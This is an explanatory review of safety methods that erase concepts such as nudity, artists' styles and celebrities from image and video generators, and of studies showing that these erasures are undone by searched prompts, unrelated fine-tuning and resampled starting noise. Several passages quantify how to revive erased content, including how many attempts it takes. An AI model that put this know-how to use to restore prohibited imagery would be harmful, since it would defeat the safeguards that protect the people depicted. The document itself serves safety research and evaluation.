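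ESD trains the model to go the other way whenever it reads the name of the unwanted concept. The training target is

ε_target = ε₀(z_t) − η [ε₀(z_t, c) − ε₀(z_t)]

Here ε₀ is the original model's noise estimate, z_t is a partly denoised picture, c is the concept's name and η sets the strength. The first term is the original model's estimate with no prompt. The bracketed term is the change that adding the concept's name makes to that estimate, and the minus sign reverses the change. If η were zero, the model being trained would learn to treat the name as an empty prompt. At η = 1, it learns to shift its estimate away from the concept by as much as the name used to shift it toward the concept.

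Training uses two copies of the model. The copy being trained receives the concept's name and produces a partly denoised picture. The frozen original then estimates the noise in that picture with and without the name, and these two estimates determine the target. Training adjusts the first copy so that its own estimate, given the name, moves towards the target. Erasure takes 1,000 of these updates and doesn't require collecting any images.

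The effect of erasing a concept depends on which weights the developer changes. Changing only the cross-attention weights, which link words in the prompt to regions of the picture, mainly affects prompts that name the concept. For example, it removes Van Gogh's style from pictures whose prompts mention him and hardly affects the styles of other painters. Nudity often appears in pictures whose prompts never mention it, so to remove it, Gandikota and colleagues changed the other weights of the denoising network instead.

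I2P is a public set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Given these prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images in which the NudeNet software detected exposed body parts, and the erased model produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data, produced 417. On this test, a short round of fine-tuning did better than a very expensive filtered training run, although the two Stable Diffusion versions also differ in other ways.

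Stronger erasure removed more nudity but also did more damage to the rest of the model. At an erasure strength of η = 1, nudity fell by 83% and the rate at which a classifier recognised unrelated objects fell by 7%. At η = 10, the reductions were 92% and 34%.

Erasing a concept can leave part of it behind and weaken the model's ability to draw other things. Researchers used ESD to erase ten everyday objects, one at a time, and had a classifier identify the pictures each model made when asked for those objects. The classifier recognised a church in 73.8% of the original model's attempts and in 54.2% after ESD had erased "church". The erased model had mostly dropped the crosses but kept the buildings. Erasing "French horn" cut its recognition from 99.6% to 0.4%, but recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 75.8% to 49.4%.

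Gandikota and colleagues concluded that developers could safely distribute an erased model's weights, a claim that later researchers contradicted by recovering erased concepts.

### Rewriting what a word means to the model

Several of the same researchers then found a way to edit the model without training it. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights directly.

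Cross-attention multiplies each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, by two matrices. One produces keys, which determine where in the picture the word applies, and the other produces values, which determine what it contributes there. UCE replaces each matrix W_old with the matrix W that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ_{i∈E} ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_{j∈P} ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

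The first term covers E, the concepts to redirect. Each has an embedding c_i and a new output v_i*, which is whatever the old matrix produced for some harmless substitute. For an artist's name the substitute might be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. The second term covers P, the concepts to preserve, and penalises any change in their outputs. Since this is a least-squares problem, the best W has an exact formula:

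W = (Σ_{i∈E} v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_{j∈P} W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_{i∈E} c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_{j∈P} c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

A computer can evaluate the formula and update the model in under a minute. The formula also explains why it is hard to erase a concept without affecting similar ones. Because W is a matrix, if "church" and "cathedral" have nearly parallel embeddings, it can redirect one and preserve the other only if its output changes sharply between the two, which disturbs the outputs for other words.

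UCE removed churches far more thoroughly than ESD. The classifier recognised a church in 8.4% of attempts, down from 73.8%, and recognition of the other nine objects rose slightly, from 78.7% to 80.2%. These are the averages for all ten objects:

| | Erased object still recognised | Other nine objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| ESD | 12.6% | 63.2% |
| UCE | 2.6% | 79.8% |

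The ranking was different for nudity, which UCE reduced by 49% and ESD by 64% on the I2P prompts. Editing the word "church" is enough because requests for a church use that word, but many I2P prompts lead to nudity without naming it.

UCE can also erase many concepts at once, but erasing too many damages the model. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists, FID, a standard measure of image quality on which lower is better, rose only from 14.5 to 15.1. With 500 erased, it was 72.4, and the images no longer matched their prompts well. They suggest that a model needs some critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities.

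### From one keyword to many prompts

Most later methods are variants of one of these two designs. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into output-based and attention-based families. Output-based methods train the model so that its noise estimate for the unwanted concept matches its estimate for a neutral one. Attention-based methods edit cross-attention, as UCE does. Methods in both families can add a second term to preserve chosen concepts.

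MACE (mass concept erasure) belongs to the same family as UCE and aims to remove many concepts from one model. SalUn (saliency unlearning) belongs to the output-based family. It uses gradients, which measure how strongly each weight affects the result, to find the weights that matter most for the concept, and then changes only those. This should limit the damage elsewhere, but the damage can still be large, as the comparison below shows.

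All these methods depend on a keyword, but a model can also produce the concept from other inputs. Pham and colleagues demonstrated this with churches too. They asked an unmodified Stable Diffusion model for a photo of a church, but mixed random noise into the prompt's embedding. A classifier still included "church" in its top five guesses for 91% of the pictures at a noise ratio of 0.3, and for 54% at a ratio of 0.5. Erasing the exact embedding of "church" may therefore leave many nearby embeddings that still produce pictures of churches.

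AdvUnlearn uses adversarial training to counter prompts altered to bring back an erased concept. The developer searches for such prompts, trains the model to resist them, and repeats the search on the updated model. This makes erasure much harder to undo by rewording, but it tends to erase too much. When Pham and colleagues used AdvUnlearn to remove five objects at once, the removal succeeded on every image, but the model produced a recognisable picture of the objects it was supposed to keep only 45.9% of the time.

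They think this happens because an altered prompt contains more than the target. A model that learns to answer "Barack Obama" with something generic may also lose the business suit and American flag that usually appear with him. Their remedy is to train the model to match a prompt such as "Henry Cavill waving" to a neutral person waving, so that the shared context cancels out and the training signal concentrates on the identity. Adding this to AdvUnlearn raised the share of preserved objects to 73.2% and lowered the erasure rate only slightly, to 98.8%.

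### Working on the picture instead of the word

Some methods from 2026 also show the model what to erase. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, combine words with reference pictures. To erase churches, they have a language model write varied descriptions, such as "gothic church" and "church tower", and train on random blends of the descriptions' embeddings:

e = Σ w_i e_i, with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1

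The conditions on the weights w_i keep each blend between real descriptions, so training does not use embeddings that mean something else. The model also receives features from generated pictures of churches at several sizes, which should help it distinguish churches from things that look similar. The training target is essentially the same as ESD's.

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines the picture that the model should produce instead. It starts with a picture that shows the concept and changes only that concept. For example, it replaces nudity with clothing that suits the scene, and a celebrity's face with that of an invented person in the same pose and lighting.

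Let z_src be the compressed original picture and z_ref the compressed edited one. As in ordinary training, the method adds noise ε to the original, giving z_t = α_t z_src + σ_t ε, where α_t and σ_t set the proportions of picture and noise. It then asks which noise estimate would make the model arrive at the edited picture:

ε_redir = (z_t − α_t z_ref) / σ_t

Substituting the expression for z_t gives

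ε_redir = ε + (α_t / σ_t)(z_src − z_ref)

This is the true noise plus a term for every difference between the two pictures. In effect, the model learns to treat nudity, or a particular face, as noise to remove.

The method trains the model towards this target both with the original prompt and with no prompt. Training without a prompt also changes what the model does when no words lead it to the concept, whereas ESD's target applies only when the model reads the concept's name. A third part of the training keeps the model's behaviour on the edited pictures the same as before. When Van Gogh's style was erased, adding this part lowered FID from 22.0 to 14.7, a considerable improvement in image quality.

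After erasure, the model sometimes adds clothes and sometimes produces a blur where the body would have been exposed. Erasing Van Gogh's style took 14 minutes on one high-end processor.

A method that relies on pictures is harder to apply to illegal content. The nudity experiment used 109 pairs of pictures, each including a nude one, and a developer could not lawfully collect or generate equivalent pairs for CSAM. ESD has a milder version of this problem because the model partly generates the concept during training, while UCE needs only words. A developer would probably erase a lawful component of the prohibited content, such as nudity, as with filtering.

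### How researchers score an erased model

A good erasure removes the concept, keeps pictures realistic and faithful to their prompts, and leaves related concepts intact. Researchers measure each separately.

For the first, they run a set of prompts and count how often a detector finds the concept. For general quality, they generate pictures from ordinary captions, often 30,000 from a dataset called COCO. FID compares the overall statistics of these pictures with those of real photographs. The CLIP score measures how well each picture matches its caption, and higher is better. Xiang and colleagues tested several nudity-erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 under the same conditions:

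| Method | Pictures with explicit nudity | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| ESD | 2.5% | 13.6 | 25.6 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 14.3 | 26.4 |
| MACE | 0.0% | 12.8 | 24.2 |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 31.1 | 23.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 15.4 | 24.1 |
| VisualErase | 0.0% | 15.5 | 26.6 |

Most of these methods score zero on ordinary prompts, so those prompts no longer distinguish between them. The methods still differ in how well they resist deliberate attempts to recover the erased content, and Xiang and colleagues found the older ones much weaker. They also differ in image quality. SalUn's pictures are clearly less realistic. MACE has a better FID than the original model but a lower CLIP score, so its pictures look realistic but match their captions less well.

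The detection figures depend heavily on the test, so percentages from different papers are not comparable, even for the same method. ESD reduced nudity by 83% in the paper that introduced it, by 64% in the UCE paper and by 93% in Xiang and colleagues' study. UCE reduced it by 49% in its own paper and by 100% in Xiang and colleagues' study. The two earlier papers both used the I2P prompts and NudeNet. Xiang and colleagues replaced NudeNet with a vision-language model because NudeNet often flagged pictures that were censored or not explicit.

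Damage to neighbouring concepts is the easiest kind to overlook. COCO captions mostly describe things unrelated to the erased concept, so Li and colleagues propose testing look-alikes separately, for example by checking whether a model can still draw a camera after guns have been erased. For nudity, the look-alikes might include swimwear, breastfeeding and medical illustration, and neither FID nor the CLIP score would show much about how well the model still draws them.

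### What newer image models changed

The early methods suited the first Stable Diffusion models, which had a separate cross-attention step and predicted noise. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux are much larger and use transformers, the kind of network used in language models. Others, such as Infinity, are not diffusion models and build a picture in successive pieces, so a target defined in terms of noise does not fit them. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) found that all of these models have a narrow layer between the text encoder and the rest of the model, and that everything the prompt contributes has to pass through it.

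Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a transcoder, a small network that imitates the layer but represents its input in a form that is easier to take apart:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc),  ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

The input x comes from the text encoder. The transcoder expands it into a much longer list z and keeps only the 32 largest entries, so each word activates a few features that are fairly specific to it. The second matrix, W_dec, turns these into the output ŷ that the original layer would have given. To erase a concept, the developer finds the features that its name activates and rewrites the corresponding columns of W_dec so that the name gives the same output as an empty prompt. Training the transcoder takes about 90 minutes for Flux, and erasing each concept then takes about a second.

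On the I2P prompts, unmodified Flux produced 605 detections of nudity, and BLOCK reduced this to 153. UCE reduced it to 173 but raised FID (lower is better) from 21.3 to 30.7, while BLOCK raised it only to 22.8. A reduction of about three quarters is useful but well short of the near-zero results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though the tests differ.

For artistic style, Kumar and colleagues report "unlearning accuracy", the share of pictures in which a classifier does not find the erased concept. It was 88.6% for BLOCK on Flux and 67.4% for UCE. But the classifier recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of pictures from unmodified Flux, so a method that did nothing would score about 68%. By this measure, UCE had no visible effect on style, and BLOCK's effect was smaller than 88.6% suggests.

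Kumar and colleagues say the replaced layer cannot be removed, even by someone who holds the weights. This holds if a user has only the edited model and changes nothing else, but a user who also has the original model, which is public in the case of Flux, could presumably restore the old layer.

### Erasure in video models

Concepts are harder to erase from video models. *CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a concept can appear gradually and change from frame to frame, so a fixed edit may miss it or cause blurring and jitter. Video models are also expensive to train, and many no longer have the separate cross-attention that UCE edits, because they process words and video together in one attention step.

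Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *T2VUnlearning*, adapted ESD to two such models, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo. These predict a velocity, roughly the direction that leads from noise to a finished video, instead of the noise itself. The target keeps the same form:

v_target = v₀(x_t) − η [v₀(x_t, c) − v₀(x_t)]

This was not enough on its own, because video models usually receive long prompts that a language model has expanded from the user's few words. After the team erased "beagle dog", the model could still show a beagle running on a grassy lawn. They therefore trained on similarly detailed prompts, but this risked making the model forget lawns as well. To prevent that, they used the model's attention to locate the concept in each frame and penalised changes elsewhere. They also chose a closely related concept to preserve, such as "person" when erasing nudity.

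The team generated 49 frames for each prompt and measured the share in which NudeNet detected nudity. SAFREE, the comparison method, removes suspicious components from the prompt without training the model.

| Model | Original | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 57.1% | 32.4% | 19.7% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 61.8% | 35.1% | 16.5% |
| HunyuanVideo | 78.1% | 48.4% | 12.7% |

HunyuanVideo's score for generating ordinary objects fell only from 88.6 to 87.0 with T2VUnlearning, but to 48.5 with SAFREE. However, T2VUnlearning still left nudity in 12.7% of frames, so at least 12.7% of clips contained some, and a user who tried a few times would probably get such a clip. The method also makes its changes in adapters inserted after each attention layer, which someone running the model could presumably leave out unless the developer had merged them into the original weights.

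Other teams avoid training the video model. *VideoEraser* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out each word of the prompt in turn to see which words bring the prompt closest to the unwanted concept. It then subtracts the part of those words' embeddings that points towards the concept. During denoising, it also steers every frame away from the concept while keeping consecutive frames consistent. It reduced unwanted content by 46% on average compared with earlier methods, across objects, artistic styles, celebrities and explicit content.

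More recent work focuses on where and when to intervene. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) presents a method that learns which layer of a video model to edit for a given concept, with about a tenth or less of the usual search effort. CleanVideo adjusts only a small part of the model's internal signals, and a gate controls when it does so. Liao and colleagues found that CleanVideo outperformed earlier methods on three video models and resisted attempts to recover the concept as long as the protected pipeline remained intact, but nobody can guarantee that on a downloaded copy.

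## Is an erased concept gone from the model?

An erased concept is usually still in the model. In most of the erased models that researchers have examined, prompting with the concept's name no longer produces it, but people can still get the model to draw it in other ways. Sometimes this takes a deliberate search. In other experiments, the concept returned after researchers fine-tuned the model on pictures of something else or ran the same prompt with different starting noise. A few methods seem to remove more, but some of the most thorough also make the model much worse at drawing other things.

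Doubts about whether these methods remove a concept arose early, when researchers found they could circumvent seven of the first techniques without changing the model's weights. Circumventing a technique shows that the developer left one route to the concept open, but it is weak evidence of how much of the concept remains, which later studies have tried to establish.

### Steering away or forgetting

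After the concept of a dog has been erased from a model, a request for a dog typically produces a coherent picture of something else. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that this is weak evidence of forgetting, because an ordinary model also produces a coherent picture when the prompt is a string of random letters. The edited model may have lost only the connection between the word "dog" and what dogs look like.

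*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* proposes two accounts of what erasing a concept, such as "dog", might do. In guidance-based avoidance, erasure disrupts the way the prompt guides denoising. The model could still draw a dog, but the word "dog" no longer steers it towards one. In destruction-based removal, erasure makes the model unlikely to draw a dog under any prompt. The word may still steer it towards a dog, but the model cannot finish one and produces something similar instead.

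To test which account fits which method, the team erased ten objects and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. These included UCE and two versions of ESD, one that changes only the cross-attention weights and one that changes more of the denoising network. RECE repeats UCE-style edits to block inputs that still revive the concept, and STEREO searches for such inputs and then trains against them. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at drawing the concept. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

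### Other routes to the same picture

The team then tried to reach each concept without relying on its name alone. One type of probe searches for an input that makes the erased model produce the concept. Another gives the model visual context, either a picture with a hole to fill in or one that the original model has partly generated. A third uses the ordinary prompt but adds random noise at every step, so that denoising can reach a wider range of images, and keeps the result closest to the concept from several attempts.

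The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. For searched inputs, it shows the result of the more successful of two searches. The last column instead gives the share of unrelated concepts the classifier could still recognise, so a high number is good there.

| Method | Concept's name | Searched input | Half-finished picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
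|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD (cross-attention) | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD (wider) | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

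All seven methods work when tested with the concept's name as the prompt. But when given an input found by search, the models edited with UCE produced the concept nearly as often as the original model did when asked for it by name, which was about 78% of the time.

Success against one probe did not predict success against another. RECE did well against one of the two searches, at 7.2%, but badly against the other. STEREO resisted both searches, yet its models completed a fifth of the half-finished pictures as the erased concept. The task-vector models did well on most probes but could still recognisably fill in the missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Gradient ascent and STEREO filled in little that made sense.

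The final version of Lu and colleagues' paper adds a probe that uses a small separate classifier. At each denoising step, the classifier estimates whether the concept is emerging and steers denoising towards it. This probe brought out traces of the concept even in models that had resisted other probes. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing erasure methods make a model avoid a concept without removing it from the model.

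The team also tracked what the models drew in place of the erased concept as the erasure grew stronger. Models erased with gradient ascent or the task vector moved steadily towards one substitute, while those erased with ESD switched to a variety of unrelated pictures. This fits the two accounts, because a model that is still guided towards a church but cannot draw one should keep drawing the same related thing. The team treats this as supporting evidence only, since steering can also produce a consistent substitute.

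### What a successful probe proves

Some of these probes add information about the concept. The more successful search technique comes from personalisation, so if it works on an erased model, the tester's pictures may have supplied part of the concept. A half-finished picture also contains part of the concept, and the steering classifier has been trained to recognise it.

The extra-noise probe is stronger evidence that the concept remains, because the model received only the original prompt and random numbers. Models erased with UCE or ESD still drew the concept in 22% to 31% of cases. Picking the best of several attempts raises that figure, but it can't add a church that the model didn't draw. Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that, if traces of a concept remain, extra noise has a nonzero probability of producing it. This result is modest because the probability could be one in a billion,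 and in practice the number of attempts needed matters far more than whether the chance is exactly zero.

A failed probe is ambiguous for a different reason. A model that has become worse at drawing in general will fail some probes for that reason alone. Gradient ascent looks the most thorough in several columns, but its models produced recognisable pictures of unrelated concepts only 52% of the time.

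Comparing the erased models with one trained from scratch without the concept would help with both problems. If a probe "recovered" churches from a model trained without them, it would be measuring what the tester contributed. Lu and colleagues instead compare the erased models with the original, so their table is more reliable for ranking the methods than for measuring how much of each concept survives. The table covers only objects and painting styles. They leave abstract ideas such as violence to later work and did not test nudity.

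### Fine-tuning on something else

Many people who download a model fine-tune it for reasons unrelated to the erased concept. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested whether such fine-tuning alone can undo an erasure. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, fine-tuned the resulting models on other examples from the same broad category, and prompted them for the erased concept. For instance, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on pictures of other, randomly chosen celebrities.

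The figures below give the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures that showed the erased concept before and after fine-tuning. "Unsafe content" means self-harm, hate, violence and harassment. SDD is closely related to ESD. SHS, like SalUn, first finds the weights that matter most for the concept. EraseDiff also works by further training.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Unsafe content |
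|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| SDD | 56% → 97% | 0% → 36% | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 100% | 32% → 88% |
| SHS | 8% → 89% | 40% → 100% | 40% → 85% |
| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 83% → 91% | 84% → 87% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

The team also erased the character Iron Man, who reappeared far less often, in at most 37% of pictures and never with UCE. Some of the changes in the table are small because the erasure had barely worked in the first place, as with SalUn on objects and UCE on unsafe content. SDD has no result for unsafe content because the erasure left the model unable to produce usable images of anything.

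Erased celebrities' faces returned after fine-tuning on pictures that did not include them, so the faces must have come from the weights. This is some of the best evidence that erased models keep what they learned. In a second study of revival after fine-tuning, George (2025) used a classifier to screen out any training image that showed the erased concept, in case the concept had slipped into the new data unnoticed. A picture of a golf club, for example, can easily contain a golf ball.

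How badly a concept resurged depended on the method. ESD became more fragile as the number of erased concepts grew, but the other six methods did not. Concepts resurged much more after methods that fine-tune the model to erase them than after UCE, which edits the weights directly. MACE, which combines the two approaches, fell in between. After UCE, fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter caused no resurgence, and fine-tuning every weight caused a little. Resurgence did not need a long or large fine-tuning run.

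The team also saw erased concepts appear without being requested. A fine-tuned model from which they had erased automobiles generated one when asked for an airplane. This happened with ESD, SDD, MACE and UCE on at least one set of objects.

UCE holds up well under fine-tuning but poorly against searched inputs because it redirects a name and leaves most of the network alone. Training on other celebrities provides no signal for restoring that particular name, and a search can succeed without using the name. A model can therefore be stable under ordinary fine-tuning and still contain nearly everything the developer wanted to remove.

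Fine-tuning an erased model on pictures of the concept also quickly restores it, even after UCE. This is weaker evidence that the concept was still hidden in the model, because a model can learn a concept it has never seen in the same way, as Stable Diffusion did with the Pokémon Sprigatito. For a developer about to publish weights, it hardly matters whether fine-tuning recovers the concept or teaches it anew, since the user gets the picture either way.

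### Why unrelated training can disturb an erasure

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a much simpler model, one whose noise estimate is a linear function of the noisy picture. Suppose that a set of directions C represents the concept and that erasure has been perfect, so the weights produce nothing along C. Fine-tuning then pushes the weights along directions of its own. The part of that push that falls within C satisfies

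‖P_C ∇L_t‖ ≥ 2 √(1 − α_t) √γ

Here ∇L_t is the gradient, which determines the push at noise level t, and P_C keeps only the part of it that lies in C. The share of noise in the picture is 1 − α_t, and γ measures how much the fine-tuning directions overlap with the concept's. If γ is above zero, fine-tuning immediately starts changing the model along the erased directions. Some overlap is likely, because portraits of different actors share features such as eyes, skin and studio lighting.

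A second bound is on the size of the resulting change. A small push can cause a large change if the training pictures vary little along the concept's directions, because the data then constrains the weights only weakly.

The theory explains less than the experiments found. Since γ is the smallest overlap between any fine-tuning direction and the concept, the bound guarantees something only if every direction overlaps. It also guarantees only that weights will change in the erased directions, not that they will return to their old values. A linear model that had completely lost an actor's face would not get it back from pictures of other people. The right face did return in the experiments, which suggests that the real erasures were never perfect and that fine-tuning on celebrities mostly repaired the link between names and faces the model still held. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open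 whether the analysis extends to real diffusion models.

### The same prompt with different noise

An erased concept can also reappear without fine-tuning or a special prompt. Many tests generate only one picture per prompt, from one fixed pattern of starting noise. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) ran 200 prompts that tend to produce nudity, each first with its standard noise and then with 20 other patterns. They then looked at the prompts that had seemed safe the first time.

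| Method | Nudity across all 4,000 pictures | Nudity from prompts that had seemed safe | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 70% | 24.7 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 81% | 55% | 24.0 |
| UCE | 33% | 25% | 24.1 |
| MACE | 31% | 22% | 24.4 |
| ESD | 13% | 7% | 22.1 |
| ACE | 12% | 4% | 23.6 |
| SalUn | 2% | 1% | 20.0 |

The paper's headline figure, that nudity returned in up to 55% of cases, comes from Forget-Me-Not, which had hardly reduced nudity, so the results for the better methods matter more. Among prompts that ESD appeared to have made safe, 7% of new pictures contained nudity. At that rate, a user would need to generate about 42 pictures for a 95% chance of getting at least one with nudity, which would take three and a half minutes at five seconds per picture. With UCE, the user would need 11 pictures for the same chance.

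The single-picture test got the overall failure rate about right, since ESD failed on 14% of pictures with the standard noise and 13% with the other patterns. But the test can misjudge individual prompts, because one clean picture does not show that a prompt is safe. UCE's 33% is not comparable with the 0% that Xiang and colleagues measured, because they used a different detector.

Komaei Koma and colleagues think this happens because erasure training draws its starting noise at random, so most updates go to noise patterns that would not have produced the concept anyway. Their remedy generates pictures from a batch of patterns, uses a classifier to find those that show the concept most strongly, and trains on these. It cut the return of nudity among seemingly safe prompts from 7% to 2% for ESD and from 4% to 0.5% for ACE, with little change in image quality. The 0.5% figure corresponds to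 about 600 attempts, or 50 minutes. They call this a consistent reduction rather than certified removal, because rare patterns may never come up in testing.

*Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) searches for starting noise that exposes what is left of an erased concept, instead of sampling noise at random, and uses the patterns it finds to strengthen the erasure. But Rusanovsky (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, found so many starting points that still lead to an erased concept that removing it completely "may be intractable".

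### Auditing the network from inside

Tests that rely on prompts all approach the network through its text input, so they can miss a concept that remains in the model. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, argue that auditors should bypass the text. Their audit inserts a partly noised picture of the concept midway through denoising and measures whether the model still reconstructs it, much as Lu and colleagues did with half-finished pictures.

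An erased concept may remain in the model because many erasure methods edit mainly the key and value matrices of cross-attention, which make up 2.23% of the denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in the larger SDXL. Such an edit can stop the word from producing the picture while leaving most of the network unchanged. In one audit of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with "golf ball" erased, methods built to resist adversarial prompts did block those prompts, but the audit still recovered images of golf balls.

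Their own method, AVCE, searches near the concept's embedding for other embeddings that produce the same pictures. It then edits both cross-attention and self-attention, through which the regions of a picture influence one another without direct input from the text. Finally, it fine-tunes both, checking each pathway separately. On SDXL, AVCE reduced nudity detections from 694 to 77, while the next best method left 236. Three kinds of adversarial prompt succeeded 12% to 15% of the time against AVCE, compared with 65% to 77% against STEREO. On an audit score where higher values mean that a model still reconstructs the concept, AVCE scored 0.21 and the other methods scored between 0.65 and 0.87.

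These are large improvements, but AVCE was trained with signals from the same audit that was later used to test it, so some of its advantage may be specific to that test. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions rest on one auditing protocol and three kinds of attack. The comparison on everyday objects is also less informative than it looks. When the team erased several objects at once from SDXL, most of the other methods left a model that still produced them in 64% to 78% of images when prompted directly, so their failure was visible without an audit. UCE and RECE did stop the objects from appearing, but only because the models had collapsed and could no longer generate much of anything.

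This kind of audit is still more useful to a developer than another list of prompts, because it examines the part of the model that an attacker with the weights would use. But a low score means only that this kind of half-finished picture did not make the model produce the erased concept.

### What erasure is still good for

Newer erasure methods resist adversarial prompts better. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) compares several methods on nudity and finds that such prompts succeed notably less often against three later ones, including its own, than against ESD and UCE. The most robust, ConceptPrune, zeroes the individual neurons associated with the concept. The paper's own method sometimes removes the whole person from the picture when a prompt would otherwise lead to nudity, but the model still draws people normally for ordinary prompts.

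Jiang shows in *Erased, But Not Forgotten* that erasure can also be reversed on newer, transformer-based image generators such as Flux. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) summarises recent research as showing that erased concepts are still often suppressed rather than removed.

Erasure is most useful in a closed service, because most of the probes described here need the weights, or at least control over the denoising steps, and the provider can withhold both. Weng (2026) reports in *M ErasureBench* that without access to the weights, recovery of erased concepts stayed below 50% for most categories in one of the tests, although disturbing the inputs raised it considerably. Those rates are far too high for a provider to rely on erasure without filters and account bans. The provider should also test any editing feature separately, because even an ordinary use, such as filling in part of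 a picture, can bring back content that a text prompt cannot.

Someone who downloads an erased model and types in plain requests will also see much less of the concept. So will a small company that adapts the model for its customers and doesn't want explicit pictures, as long as its fine-tuning doesn't undo the erasure. Suriyakumar and colleagues still consider erasure a valuable tool for developers. They ask who is responsible when a company fine-tunes a "safe" model for a harmless purpose and unknowingly restores what the developer removed.

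### The price of a thorough erasure

Lu and colleagues found that the erasure methods that were hardest to undo also did the most damage to other concepts. They attribute this to the fact that destroying a concept changes which pictures the model is likely to produce, which also distorts related concepts. After erasure with gradient ascent or STEREO, the model produced roughly a third fewer recognisable pictures of unrelated things than the original model probably would have, while UCE caused only a very small drop.

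The amount of image quality lost for a given gain in erasure varies, though. In *TRCE*, Chen (2025) measured how the result changes as erasure covers more synonyms for an unwanted concept. With one term, adversarial prompts succeeded 57.4% of the time. With 20 terms, they succeeded 9.8% of the time, while FID (lower is better) had risen from 10.9 to 11.9 and the CLIP score had fallen from 31.0 to 30.7. That was a large improvement for a small loss of quality, but going from 20 terms to 50 lowered adversarial success only to 7.5% and reduced image quality almost as much as all the earlier steps together. The better choice of starting noise also made erasure stronger with little loss of quality, so some of the damage done by earlier methods was probably avoidable.

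Some loss of related images may be unavoidable, because it isn't clear where a concept ends. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose Edvard Munch's, and say that current methods don't offer that control. A provider that keeps its weights private can erase lightly, preserve related images and use filters to catch some of the prohibited content that gets through. A developer who publishes the weights can't rely on filters, and would have to erase far more aggressively to get protection that fine-tuning might still undo.

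## Can safeguards be built to survive fine-tuning?

Safeguards can be built to survive fine-tuning to some extent. Researchers have built image models in which an erased concept stays mostly erased after ordinary fine-tuning, even though the same kind of fine-tuning brings the concept back in other erased models. Fine-tuning on pictures of the concept itself still brings it back, but more slowly. How much more slowly is uncertain, because durability is hard to test. The best-known safeguard for text models, for example, looked much weaker when a second team repeated the original tests.

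### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary erasure trains a model to behave well with the exact weights it is released with, but does not account for the nearby weights that fine-tuning will produce. To build a tamper-resistant safeguard, the developer simulates attacks during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the prohibited material, measures how much of the ability returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attempt recovers less. The developer repeats this process many times.

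The idea comes from meta-learning, a group of techniques for finding starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly. Here the developer instead looks for starting weights that make one particular task hard to learn. Henderson and colleagues proposed this for small language models in 2022, and other teams have since applied it to image classifiers, diffusion models and large language models.

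The developer also has to preserve the model's other abilities. A model whose weights were all overwritten with random numbers would resist fine-tuning very well, but it would be useless.

### TAR, the best-known text version

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance). They first applied an ordinary safeguard to a language model with 8 billion parameters, scrambling its internal response to text about a hazardous subject. They then trained the model to keep that safeguard, repeating these steps 750 times:

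1. In the inner loop, TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps on text about the subject.
2. In the outer loop, TAR measures how well the fine-tuned copy handles such text and calculates which change to the copy's weights would make it do worse.
3. TAR applies that change to the original weights, together with a second change that protects ordinary ability.

An exact calculation would trace how each original weight influenced all 64 steps, which would take far too much computing power. TAR treats the shift caused by fine-tuning as a fixed amount instead, so that a correction worked out for the copy also applies to the original. The whole procedure makes this sum as small as possible:

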